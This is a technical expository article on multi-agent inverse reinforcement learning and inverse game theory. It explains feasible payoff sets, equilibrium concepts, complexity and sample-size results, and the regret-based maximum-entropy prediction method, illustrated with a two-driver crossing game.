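# Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Game Theory

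## What is an inverse game?

Game theory usually predicts players' behavior from their payoffs, and inverse game theory infers payoffs from behavior. An *inverse game* consists of a game whose payoffs are unknown and a record of how the players behaved, and the task is to find payoffs that would explain the record. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani et al., 2026) states the central question as which utility functions could have produced the observed equilibrium behavior. When the game unfolds over many steps, the problem is usually called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Its main uses are in markets, auctions, traffic, driving, robotics and security, where behavior is often easy to record and objectives are private.

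### Two drivers at a crossing

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either stops or goes. Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, a set of lecture slides, gives this game the following payoffs, with driver 1's number first:

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

A *payoff* is the number that a player (also called an agent) tries to maximize. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and a collision gives each driver −100. A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A player's *best response* is the policy that earns the most given what the others do. Driver 1's best response is to wait if driver 2 goes and to go if driver 2 waits.

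A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The crossing has three. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, both drivers randomize. If driver 1 stops with probability p, driver 2 gets 0 from stopping and an average of p − 100(1 − p) from going. Driver 2 has a reason to randomize only if these payoffs are equal, which gives p = 100/101. By symmetry, driver 2 stops with the same probability. Both cars then stop in about 98% of meetings and crash in about one in 10,000, and each driver earns 0 on average.

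Real drivers do better with a traffic light. The light picks "1 goes, 2 stops" or "1 stops, 2 goes" with equal probability and tells each driver what to do. No pair of independent policies can reproduce this pattern, since two drivers who each went half the time, independently, would crash in a quarter of their meetings. Yet both have good reason to obey the light. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so going would cost 100. The name for such an arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*: a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by deviating after seeing their own recommended action. In symbols, for every player i, every recommended action â and every alternative a*,

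E[uᵢ(a) | aᵢ = â] ≥ E[uᵢ(a*, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ = â],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, a is the joint action and a₋ᵢ is the part of it that the other players choose. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which a player's recommendation carries no news about anybody else.

Regret and the Nash gap measure how far behavior is from equilibrium. A player's *regret* is the most that player could have gained by deviating while the others kept to their behavior. If both drivers toss a fair coin, each earns −24.75 on average and could have earned 0 by always stopping, so each has a regret of 24.75. The *Nash gap* is the largest regret of any player, also 24.75 here, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) defines the gap this way and notes that one can also add the regrets up. It calls such measures oblivious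 because they hold the other players' behavior fixed. They leave out, for example, how other drivers might respond to one who starts running red lights.

Regret also gives a looser notion of equilibrium, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by ignoring the recommendations and always playing the same action. Roth shows that when all players use low-regret learning algorithms, their record of play comes close to such an equilibrium over time, even if none of them computes one.

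### The same crossing with the payoffs hidden

Suppose the payoffs in the table are unknown, and a camera records that driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always stops. If this is a Nash equilibrium, we can infer only that driver 1 likes going at least as much as stopping when driver 2 stops, and that driver 2 likes stopping at least as much as going when driver 1 goes. Driver 2 never went, so the record doesn't limit driver 1's payoff for a crash, which could be −100, −1 or +50. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) make the general point that an observed equilibrium constrains a player's rewards only against the actions that the opponents actually took.

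The *feasible set* is the set of all payoff functions under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium. Its size depends partly on which equilibrium the players played. If the drivers had played the random equilibrium, a long enough record would have narrowed the set further, because a driver is indifferent at p = 100/101 only if the loss from crashing rather than stopping is exactly 100 times the gain from going rather than waiting at an empty crossing. The traffic light would have given two inequalities for each driver, which don't determine this ratio.

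A game in which every outcome has a payoff of zero is consistent with any observed behavior, because no player can gain by deviating and so whatever the players did was an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that the same is true of any game whose payoffs are constant across strategies. More data cannot rule out the zero-payoff solution. Doing so requires an assumption beyond the data, such as a restricted family of payoff functions or a principle for choosing among the feasible ones. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set of feasible payoff functions first and leave the choice to whoever uses the set.

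### Games that unfold over time

Drivers do not make one choice at a crossing. They slow down, watch each other and adjust. A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, describes this kind of interaction, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, define it by six ingredients:

- the number of agents, n
- a set of states s, for instance the positions and speeds of both cars
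- a set of actions for each agent; one action from each agent makes up a joint action a
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′
- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i at each step
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count

"Reward" is the usual word for the payoff of a single step. A policy πᵢ now gives the probability of each action in each state, and π stands for all the agents' policies together. The *value* of state s to agent i is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

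Vᵢ(s; π) = E[rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s].

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Goktas and colleagues instead interpret γ as the probability that the game continues after each step.

The equilibrium concepts carry over with values in place of payoffs. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies. The Nash gap is the largest increase in value that any one agent could get by switching policy alone. A Markov game with a single state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game like the crossing. An *inverse Markov game* keeps everything in the list except the rewards. The observer typically sees histories of states and actions and has to estimate the policies from them.

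### One agent and several

With only one agent, a Markov game becomes a *Markov decision process*, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest value, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behavior and looks for a reward function that makes it optimal. In an early success, described by Arora and Doshi in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded data and used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers. The well-known difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the optimal policies, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms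 for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this ambiguity "degeneracy". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the observation to Russell in 1998 and add that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not remove the ambiguity.

With several agents, each agent's environment includes the others. Deng and colleagues explain that if the others' policies stay fixed, the rewards and transitions that agent i faces depend only on the state and i's own action. Agent i then has an ordinary decision process to solve, and an observer could in principle apply single-agent methods to one agent after another. But if the others' policies change, so does agent i's decision process. At the crossing, going is worth +1 to driver 1 if driver 2 always stops, −0.01 if driver 2 stops 99 times in 100, and −49.5 if driver 2 stops half the time. Driver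 1's preferences are the same in all three cases, but the best response changes from going to stopping between the first and the second.

"Optimal" is also harder to define in a game. For one agent it means achieving the highest value, but in a game that value depends on what the others do. The observer therefore has to assume an equilibrium concept, and that assumption affects what can be inferred from the data. Suppose a record from the crossing with the traffic light shows that each car goes in half the meetings and the two never go together. The cars' choices are not independent, so no payoffs make this a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, but many make it a correlated equilibrium. If the camera also recorded the color of the light, the observer could treat the color as a state, and the same driving would then be a Nash equilibrium under those payoffs. Some researchers also drop the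 assumption of exact best responses and use a *quantal response equilibrium* instead, in which agents choose better actions more often but not always.

A game can have several equilibria with different values for an agent, whereas a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value. The two drivers expect payoffs of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0, depending on which Nash equilibrium they play, and one half each if they obey the light. Freihaut and Ramponi call this the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and multi-agent problems. Single-agent researchers often judge a recovered reward by comparing the value of the resulting policy with the value the expert achieved. In a game, an equilibrium may give an agent less than the expert got, so Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap instead. *Equilibrium selection* determines which equilibrium the agents play. On the road, it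 may be a convention such as giving way to the right, which can't be inferred from the payoffs alone. Economists face the same problem when a market has room for only one of two firms.

### Explaining and predicting

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred payoffs will be used. The most modest aim is to *explain observed behavior* by finding payoffs under which it is an equilibrium. Every payoff function in the feasible set does this, including the zero function, so a good fit is weak evidence of what the agents want. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behavior, is deliberately limited to this aim. Its stated goal is to find a representative reward for each agent that is compatible with the data, because demonstrations in general-sum Markov games, where one agent's gain need not be another's loss, do not determine the rewards uniquely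 without further assumptions.

Another aim is to *predict behavior in the same game*, with the same rules and participants. The zero function fails here because it makes all behavior an equilibrium and so predicts nothing. An observer needs an inferred game and one equilibrium of it that matches the data, a pair that Goktas and colleagues call a simulacrum. They fitted one to time-series data from Spanish electricity markets and predicted prices better than ARIMA, a widely used statistical forecasting method. Accurate prediction does not require the true payoffs. If driver 1 has always gone and driver 2 has always stopped, the forecast for tomorrow is the same whether driver 1 values a crash at −100 or at +50.

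*Predicting behavior after a change* is harder. A prediction about rules, opponents or conditions that nobody has observed is a *counterfactual*. If an ambulance that never stops replaces driver 2, a driver 1 with a crash payoff of −100 gives way, while one with a crash payoff of +50 drives into it, although both payoffs fit the old record perfectly. Bergerault and colleagues prove a result of this type for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They construct a case in which observing the follower's response to one fixed leader policy cannot guarantee the leader a nearly optimal policy later, however many observations there are.

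This is a problem because the best argument for inferring rewards is that they remain useful when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi report Russell's view that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. In a game, that argument holds only for the parts of the reward that the data constrain. Even an observer who knew every payoff would still have to predict which equilibrium the agents would move to after the change.

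Economists have faced this problem for some time. According to *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020), they commonly estimate a game and then use its equilibria to predict the effects of a new policy, but multiple equilibria often prevent them from identifying the model uniquely. The same paper cites work that obtains a unique counterfactual prediction without identifying the full model. So for some policy changes, a useful prediction may not require the complete payoffs.

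### Origins

The field began separately in control theory and machine learning. In control theory, Kalman posed the inverse optimal control problem in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). He asked which performance index makes a given control law optimal. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) names his treatment of linear systems with quadratic costs as the first detailed analysis. In machine learning, Russell took up the problem in a 1998 paper, followed by Ng and Russell in 2000. Natarajan and colleagues extended it to several agents in 2010.

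Since Samuelson's 1948 work on revealed preference, economists have asked whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function. For games, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Tamer (2003) and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) with showing how to learn about firms' payoffs from their decisions to enter a market, without assuming which of several equilibria the firms play. Computer scientists took up the problem later. Waugh and colleagues worked on inferring payoffs from correlated equilibria in 2011, and in 2015 Kuleshov and Schrijvers studied, under the name "inverse game theory", when a computer can efficiently find payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium.

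## Which payoffs fit an observed equilibrium of a one-shot game?

In the equilibrium conditions, probabilities multiply payoffs. Someone who knows the payoffs and wants an equilibrium has to solve for the probabilities. An observer who knows how the players behave already has the probabilities, so only the payoffs are unknown, and the conditions are linear in them. If p(a) is the probability of joint action a, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium can be written as

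Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ, with one inequality for each player, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′. For a Nash equilibrium, p is the product of the players' policies.

### The traffic light

Suppose the light produces (stop, go) and (go, stop) half the time each. Driver 1 has four unknown payoffs, which we can write with driver 1's own action first: u(stop, stop), u(stop, go), u(go, stop) and u(go, go). The light never produces (stop, stop) or (go, go), so those terms drop out and two inequalities remain:

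- when driver 1 sees green, ½ [u(go, stop) − u(stop, stop)] ≥ 0
- when driver 1 sees red, ½ [u(stop, go) − u(go, go)] ≥ 0

The first bracket, g, is the gain from going when the other car waits, and the second, c, is the loss from crashing instead of waiting. The feasible set is then g ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0. In the original table, g is 1 and c is 100. UPC's *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of lecture slides, has a crossing where a driver gets 4 if both stop, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 5 for going while the other waits, and 0 for a crash. Here g and c are both 1, so the same light is an equilibrium.

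The same change to the traffic light can help drivers in one game and hurt them in the other. If a light showed red to both drivers in a third of meetings and otherwise gave green to one of them at random, drivers would obey it in both games. It would raise each driver's average payoff from 3 to 3⅓ in the UPC game but lower it from ½ to ⅓ in the original game. A traffic engineer cannot tell which game the drivers are playing from a record of the ordinary light, however long.

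Some of this ambiguity would remain no matter how much behavior we observed. For example, adding 4 to driver 1's payoff whenever driver 2 stops changes neither g nor c. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding amounts that depend only on what the others do, never changes best responses. It also proves that no other rule that transforms each payoff separately has this property in every game. Driver 1's behavior could therefore reveal at most the ratio of c to g. The randomized equilibrium would determine this ratio, which the light leaves undetermined.

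### Games with many players

Twenty drivers with two options each have 2²⁰ joint actions, so each driver has about a million payoffs. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) avoid listing them all by studying *succinct games*, in which a short list of parameters determines all of a player's payoffs. In a *graphical game*, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbors. If the twenty drivers form a ring, each has two neighbors, and eight numbers per driver are enough. In a *congestion game*, players choose resources such as roads, and the parameters are each road's delay for each possible number of users.

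Kuleshov and Schrijvers write player i's payoffs as uᵢ = Oᵢvᵢ. The vector vᵢ lists the value to player i of each outcome that matters to that player, such as "I am on road A with two other drivers". The *outcome matrix* Oᵢ has a row for every joint action and a column for every outcome, with a 1 where the joint action brings about the outcome and a 0 elsewhere. A player's payoff is thus the sum of the values of the outcomes that occur.

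This matrix still has a million rows, but the observer never has to build it. When the players act independently, the inequality comparing an action a that player i uses with an alternative a′ becomes

Σₒ vᵢ(o) [Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a′)] ≥ 0,

where Pr(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if player i chooses a and the others behave as observed. A game has the *equilibrium summation property* if a computer can find these probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In a congestion game it can, by adding the other drivers one at a time and updating the probability of each total.

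For example, suppose driver 1 always takes road A, while two other drivers each take A with probability 0.2 and road B otherwise. If d_A(k) is the delay on A with k users, driver 1's choice implies

0.64 d_A(1) + 0.32 d_A(2) + 0.04 d_A(3) ≤ 0.04 d_B(1) + 0.32 d_B(2) + 0.64 d_B(3).

The inequality is reversed because delays are costs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require a correlated equilibrium to be described as a mixture of a manageable number of independent patterns (two for the traffic light), and they add up the terms for each pattern.

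The complete problem is to minimize Σ f(vᵢ), subject to all these inequalities and to the condition that the entries of each vᵢ add up to 1. The observer chooses f. With f = 0, the problem is a linear program that returns an arbitrary set of consistent values. Other choices of f can favor certain explanations, such as those in which few outcomes matter. Records from days when different roads were closed only add more inequalities. The method covers most of the standard succinct games, including graphical, congestion, scheduling and network design games.

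Making the values add up to 1 excludes all-zero payoffs but not constant ones. At the crossing, a payoff of ¼ for every outcome meets every condition. Kuleshov and Schrijvers notice this problem in graphical games and suggest requiring nonnegative values and maximizing their entropy, but this would select the constant solution, because entropy is highest when all the values are equal. A better constraint would require that some action affect the payoff, for instance by setting g + c = 1 at the crossing.

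### Why explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and its hardest members have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Part of the difficulty is that the solver must work out which actions each player uses, and with n actions there are about 2ⁿ possible sets per player. With more than two players, the solver must also handle products of unknown probabilities. An observer, by contrast, can read the actions and their probabilities from the record of play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers remark that Nash equilibria may describe human behavior poorly because they are hard to compute. If so, the ease of finding payoffs that fit an equilibrium is no evidence that people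 could have found it.

The difficulty of computing a correlated equilibrium depends on the number of actions, which qualifies Kuleshov and Schrijvers's view that correlated equilibria are easy both to compute and to explain. Computing one is easy if each player has a manageable list of actions, but *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in some games where players choose from a large, many-dimensional set. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) places congestion and routing games outside the easy class, since a road network can have exponentially many routes. Large action sets can also make the inverse problem harder, because its linear program has an inequality for every pair of actions.

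The inverse problem also becomes hard if the observer has to infer the game's structure, such as who affects whom, along with the payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that this is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause of a formula is true. A clause is true if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "x is true" or "y is false".

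The construction has a player for each variable, a game for each clause and one extra player with a single action. In each game, exactly one of the three players in the clause is linked to the extra player, and the observer doesn't know which. A player chooses T if making their variable true would satisfy the clause, and F if making it false would. The observer also sees every player choose both T and F in games where they have no link, so players must be indifferent between the two when unlinked. The construction rules out players who are always indifferent, so each player must strictly prefer either T or F when linked, and that preference is the same in every game. An observer who finds links and payoffs that fit these choices has therefore found truth values for the variables that satisfy every clause. The payoffs are easy to find if the links are known, but with m clauses there are 3ᵐ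 ways to place the links.

### When payoffs shift between observations

So far the observer has known the equilibrium exactly, and the payoffs have stayed fixed. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett, 2016) lets the payoffs vary. The observer sees several correlated equilibria, each from a slightly different version of the same underlying game. For example, two firms might compete in several cities, or drivers might face different roadworks each day. The observer knows a limit on how much the payoffs shift, but not the distribution of the shifts or how the players choose among equilibria.

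An underlying game is consistent with the record if, for each observation, some shifted game within the limit has the observed equilibrium. The shifted games are also unknown, but the conditions on them are linear or at least convex, so a computer can search the whole set of consistent games efficiently. It can also find the set's *diameter*, the largest difference in any one payoff between two consistent games. A small diameter means every consistent game is close to the true one. Without further information, the diameter is infinite, because the payoffs could all equal the same constant, however large.

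Known changes in payoffs can help narrow the set of payoffs that fit. A driver who keeps using a road after the city imposes a $5 toll must prefer it to the free alternative by roughly $5 or more, which rules out payoffs that are the same for every outcome. In a simulated game where two firms decided whether to enter a market, larger known changes helped center the set of fitting payoffs on the true ones, because they produced new equilibria.

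Observing what players earn, such as each firm's quarterly revenue, also helps. Each observed equilibrium then gives an approximate equation for the average of the unknown payoffs, weighted by how often each joint action occurs. If there are as many linearly independent equilibria as joint actions, Ziani and colleagues bound the error in any payoff by 2‖E⁻¹‖ times the limit on the shifts, where the rows of the matrix E are the observed equilibria. The error is at most twice the limit if the observer has seen every joint action played with certainty. ‖E⁻¹‖ is large when the equilibria resemble one another, and if they are nearly identical, two very different games can fit them all.

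The consistent set can be very small when the observer knows the form of the game. Ziani and colleagues simulated ten firms that chose how much to produce, with a known price formula and unknown linear costs that averaged about 0.01 per unit. The diameter of the consistent set was about a third of the average cost with one observation, 3% with ten and less than 1% with a hundred. Output is continuous, so a firm that produces anything must equate marginal revenue and marginal cost. Each observation therefore gives an equation, whereas the traffic light example gave only an inequality. This precision is not guaranteed if the observer has the wrong price formula.

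### Estimating the whole set from a sample

Barbara and colleagues keep the payoffs fixed and ask how much data the observer needs. Two players have n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. In every round, each player independently draws an action from a fixed policy, and the observer sees only the actions. The observer counts how often each player used each action, treats these frequencies as the policies, and returns every game in which they form an equilibrium.

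To judge the answer one needs a distance between two sets of games. Take the distance between two games to be the largest difference in any payoff. The *Hausdorff distance* between sets X and Y is then

H(X, Y) = max { sup_{x∈X} inf_{y∈Y} d(x, y), sup_{y∈Y} inf_{x∈X} d(x, y) }.

The distance between two sets of games is the farthest that any game in either set lies from the other set. The intervals [0, 1] and [0, 3] are 2 apart, because the point 3 is 2 away from the nearest point of [0, 1]. Checking both directions matters because an observer who returned every possible game would never miss a feasible game, but would include many that are far from any feasible one.

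Exact equilibrium play is a difficult case. Suppose driver 2 always stops and driver 1 always goes. Driver 1 must like going at least as much as stopping, so g ≥ 0. If driver 1 instead stops once in a million meetings, exact equilibrium requires indifference, so g = 0. A thousand observations would almost certainly look the same in both cases, yet the feasible sets are far apart. A game with g = 2 belongs to the first set, and the closest game in the second set differs from it by 1 in some payoff. The probability of stopping could be even smaller, so no finite sample is enough in the worst case.

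Barbara and colleagues propose two assumptions that avoid this problem. The first is that players use each action either never or with probability at least π_min. The second is only that play is an α-approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by deviating. A driver who stops with probability π loses πg as a result, so the second assumption requires πg ≤ α. With π at one in a million and α = 0.01, this allows any g up to 10,000, so the rare stop places no restriction on payoffs that lie between −1 and 1.

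The table gives the minimax rate, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This is the number of samples that the best possible procedure needs in the worst case to get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Assumption about play | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | No finite number is enough |
| Exact equilibrium, actions in use have probability at least π_min | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
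| α-approximate equilibrium | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) |

The term with π_min comes from having to find out which actions the players use. Being 95% sure of seeing an action that a player uses 1% of the time takes about 300 rounds. The term with ε² comes from estimating the frequencies, and halving the error quadruples this term. With approximate play, actions with a probability near α affect the set most. They appear only about once every 1/α rounds, so making α ten times smaller requires ten times as much data. For approximate play, Barbara and colleagues prove that their procedure achieves the rate in the table only when ε is below about 1/√n.

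The rates are the same for general-sum games and zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The proofs differ because in a zero-sum game one payoff matrix has to satisfy both players' conditions. Estimating the general-sum set and keeping only its zero-sum members isn't enough, because this bounds only one direction of the Hausdorff distance.

Estimating payoffs from exact play is therefore harder when players may use some actions extremely rarely, but it can be easier when they don't, because the factor 1/α disappears. An observer who suspects exact play can still estimate the α-approximate set, which is certain to contain the true payoffs but also includes more false ones. All these results assume that policies never change, so they don't cover players who are still learning the game.

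### Settling on one payoff function

Many applications require a single estimate of the payoffs, but an observer who only wants a forecast can choose the prediction by maximum entropy without estimating the payoffs.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up the players' regrets at the observed behavior and choose the payoff parameters that minimize the total. This works even when no parameters fit the data exactly. If payoffs are linear in the parameters, the total is convex in them, and minimizing it requires computing each player's best response but not an equilibrium. The parameters must add up to 1, since otherwise zero payoffs would give zero regret.

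In a simulation with 20 firms selling in seven markets, the method stayed accurate when observations were noisy, while an established method based on first-order conditions gave degenerate estimates. But Feik and colleagues also prove that the two methods minimize the same quantity when a player's payoff is linear in that player's own choice. That includes randomized play at the crossing, so their method would be no better there.

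In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui and colleagues (2025) choose the *incenter* of the set of parameters that fit. This set is a cone, because multiplying all the parameters by a positive number doesn't change whether they fit, and its incenter is the direction at the greatest angle from the boundary. Small errors in the data move the boundary, so the incenter is the choice most likely to remain feasible. For the traffic light, the incenter is g = c, which makes a crash only as bad as a missed chance to go. In the original game, a crash is a hundred times as bad.

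## Can behavior be predicted without choosing one payoff function?

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) presents a method for predicting behavior without estimating payoffs. The method requires that players have no more regret under the prediction than under the observed behavior, whatever their payoffs are. Many predictions usually meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

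### No more regret than in the record

The method assumes that payoffs are linear in known features: uᵢ(a) = w · θᵢ(a). The vector θᵢ(a) lists player i's outcomes under joint action a, such as minutes of travel and liters of fuel, and w contains the unknown weights. The crossing example needs only two features: whether a driver gets through while the other waits, and whether the driver crashes. Their weights in the original table are 1 and −100.

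A deviation f replaces one of a player's actions with another, for instance going instead of stopping. Let r_f(p) be the average change in that player's features if joint actions follow the distribution p and the player makes this switch. The player then gains w · r_f(p) on average, and the largest gain from any deviation by any player is

R(p, w) = max_f w · r_f(p).

Leaving every action unchanged also counts as a deviation, so R is never negative, and it is zero at a correlated equilibrium. If p̃ is the recorded behavior and p̂ the prediction, Waugh and colleagues require

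R(p̂, w) ≤ R(p̃, w) for every w.

The inequality must hold for every w because any w could be the players' true weights. If it failed for the true weights, the players could gain more by deviating from the predicted behavior than from the recorded behavior. The recorded behavior need not be an equilibrium. If the players made mistakes, the prediction may include mistakes that lose them as much payoff.

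There is one condition for each w, so there are infinitely many, but the crossing example shows how to replace them with a finite number. Suppose a camera records four meetings, and driver 1 goes alone in three and driver 2 in one. If driver 1 stopped instead of going, the average change in the two features would be (−¾, 0). If driver 1 went instead of stopping, it would be (0, ¼). The corresponding changes for driver 2 are (−¼, 0) and (0, ¾). Together with (0, 0), for no deviation, these points span a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−¾, 0) and (0, ¾).

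A prediction meets the condition exactly when all its feature changes lie inside this triangle. If one lay outside, a straight line would separate it from the triangle, and the direction perpendicular to that line would give a set of weights under which the prediction has more regret than the record. Any prediction that includes crashes fails, because a driver who stopped instead of going would crash less often. That feature change has a negative second coordinate, and no point in the triangle does. Predictions in which both drivers sometimes stop at the same time fail for a similar reason. In the remaining predictions, exactly one driver goes, and the probability that it is driver 1 is between ¼ and ¾.

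In general, every feature change under the prediction must be a weighted average of the changes under the record:

r_f(p̂) = Σ μ(f, f′) r_f′(p̃), with μ(f, f′) ≥ 0 and Σ μ(f, f′) = 1,

where both sums run over the deviations f′. These conditions are linear in p̂ and μ. Waugh and colleagues call the set of predictions that satisfy them the *inverse correlated equilibrium polytope*. It is never empty, because the record belongs to it.

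The range from ¼ to ¾ exists only because the two drivers share the same weights. If each driver had separate weights, the method could only repeat the record, in which driver 1 goes three times in four. So what the method can learn beyond the observed frequencies depends on which features and weights the observer assumes the players share.

### Why entropy selects one prediction

The entropy of a distribution is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a). With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if each driver is equally likely to go and 0.56 if the odds are three to one in favor of one driver. The method therefore predicts even odds at the crossing. Entropy is strictly concave and the polytope is convex, so there is always exactly one maximum.

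Forecasters often measure error by *log-loss*, the average of −log of the probability they gave to what happened. Waugh and colleagues show that the prediction with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case log-loss if the true behavior can be anything in the polytope, which is the argument for choosing it. At the crossing, even odds give a log-loss of 0.69 whatever the true behavior is. Odds of three to one for driver 1 give 0.56 if driver 1 goes three times in four, but 1.11 if driver 2 does.

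### Computing the prediction

Solving this problem directly means finding a probability for every joint action. Its *dual*, an equivalent problem with one unknown for each constraint, is usually much smaller. Here the unknowns are vectors λ_f, one for each deviation, and each can be read as a set of payoff weights. The dual problem is to minimize

Σ_f max_f′ [λ_f · r_f′(p̃)] + log Σ_a exp(−Σ_f λ_f · r_f(a)),

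where r_f(a) is the change in features if the player makes deviation f at joint action a. The solution gives the prediction

p̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f λ_f · r_f(a)),

so joint actions that players would regret get a low probability.

The gradient with respect to λ_f is r_f*(p̃) − r_f(p̂), where f* is the deviation that would have gained the most in the record under the weights λ_f. At each step, the algorithm computes the current prediction, finds f* for every f, and adjusts λ_f to reduce the difference. Because the dual is convex, the algorithm converges to the best solution.

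When seven drivers each choose among four routes, there are 16,384 joint actions but only 84 switches from one route to another. With four features, the dual has 672 unknowns, while the direct problem has more than 30,000. Each step in solving the dual still requires a sum over all joint actions, which is slow in large games unless the game's structure breaks up the sum, as in some graphical games.

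### How many observations it takes

The algorithm uses the record only through the averages r_f(p̃). If there are |Φ| deviations and K features, it has to estimate |Φ|K averages, however many joint actions there are. The chance that any one of them is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible feature change is at most 2 exp(−ε²M/2) after M observations. Adding up these chances shows that all the averages are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

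M ≥ (2/ε²) log(2|Φ|K/δ).

For the seven drivers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,900 observations. With fourteen drivers, the number of joint actions rises to 268 million, but the bound rises only to about 2,040.

The guarantee is that, with enough data, the predicted behavior gives players at most slightly more regret under their true payoffs than their true behavior does. A prediction can meet this standard and still be far from what the players do.

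### The experiments

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with seven drivers going home at rush hour. The features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The simulated drivers cared mainly about time and a little about fuel, and their behavior was an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen to maximize their total payoff.

With few observations, the method predicted better than the observed frequencies (smoothed to avoid zeros), a logistic model based on the outcomes' features, and single-agent inverse reinforcement learning applied to each driver separately. It came close to its best performance after 16 observations. The observed frequencies overtook it only after about 10,000 observations, nearly as many as there were possible outcomes. They eventually predicted better, as expected, because they converge to the true behavior and the method is not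 guaranteed to.

The method can also predict behavior in an unobserved game if the features are the same. Players may be unable to avoid some additional regret in the new game, so the program penalizes violations of the regret condition rather than forbidding them. The researchers made four changes to the routing game and compared the method with the logistic model. They couldn't use the observed frequencies, which don't carry over to a game with different routes or drivers. The table gives the log-loss (lower is better). The true behavior would have scored about 2.7.

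| Change to the game | Logistic model | Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The method removed about 40% to 75% of the logistic model's excess error. But the simulated drivers were designed to play an approximate correlated equilibrium, which favors a method based on regret. The experiment couldn't show whether real people behave this way.

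In 2013 the same researchers turned to real decisions, using laboratory market-entry games and data on hotels in Texas. Economists have their own methods for estimating payoffs from such entry decisions. The laboratory data came from a contest to predict people's choices, which Erev, Ert and Roth organized and described in *A choice prediction competition for market entry games*. The contest used one experiment for fitting models and another for testing them on new games drawn at random from the same distribution.

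### When the payoffs are known

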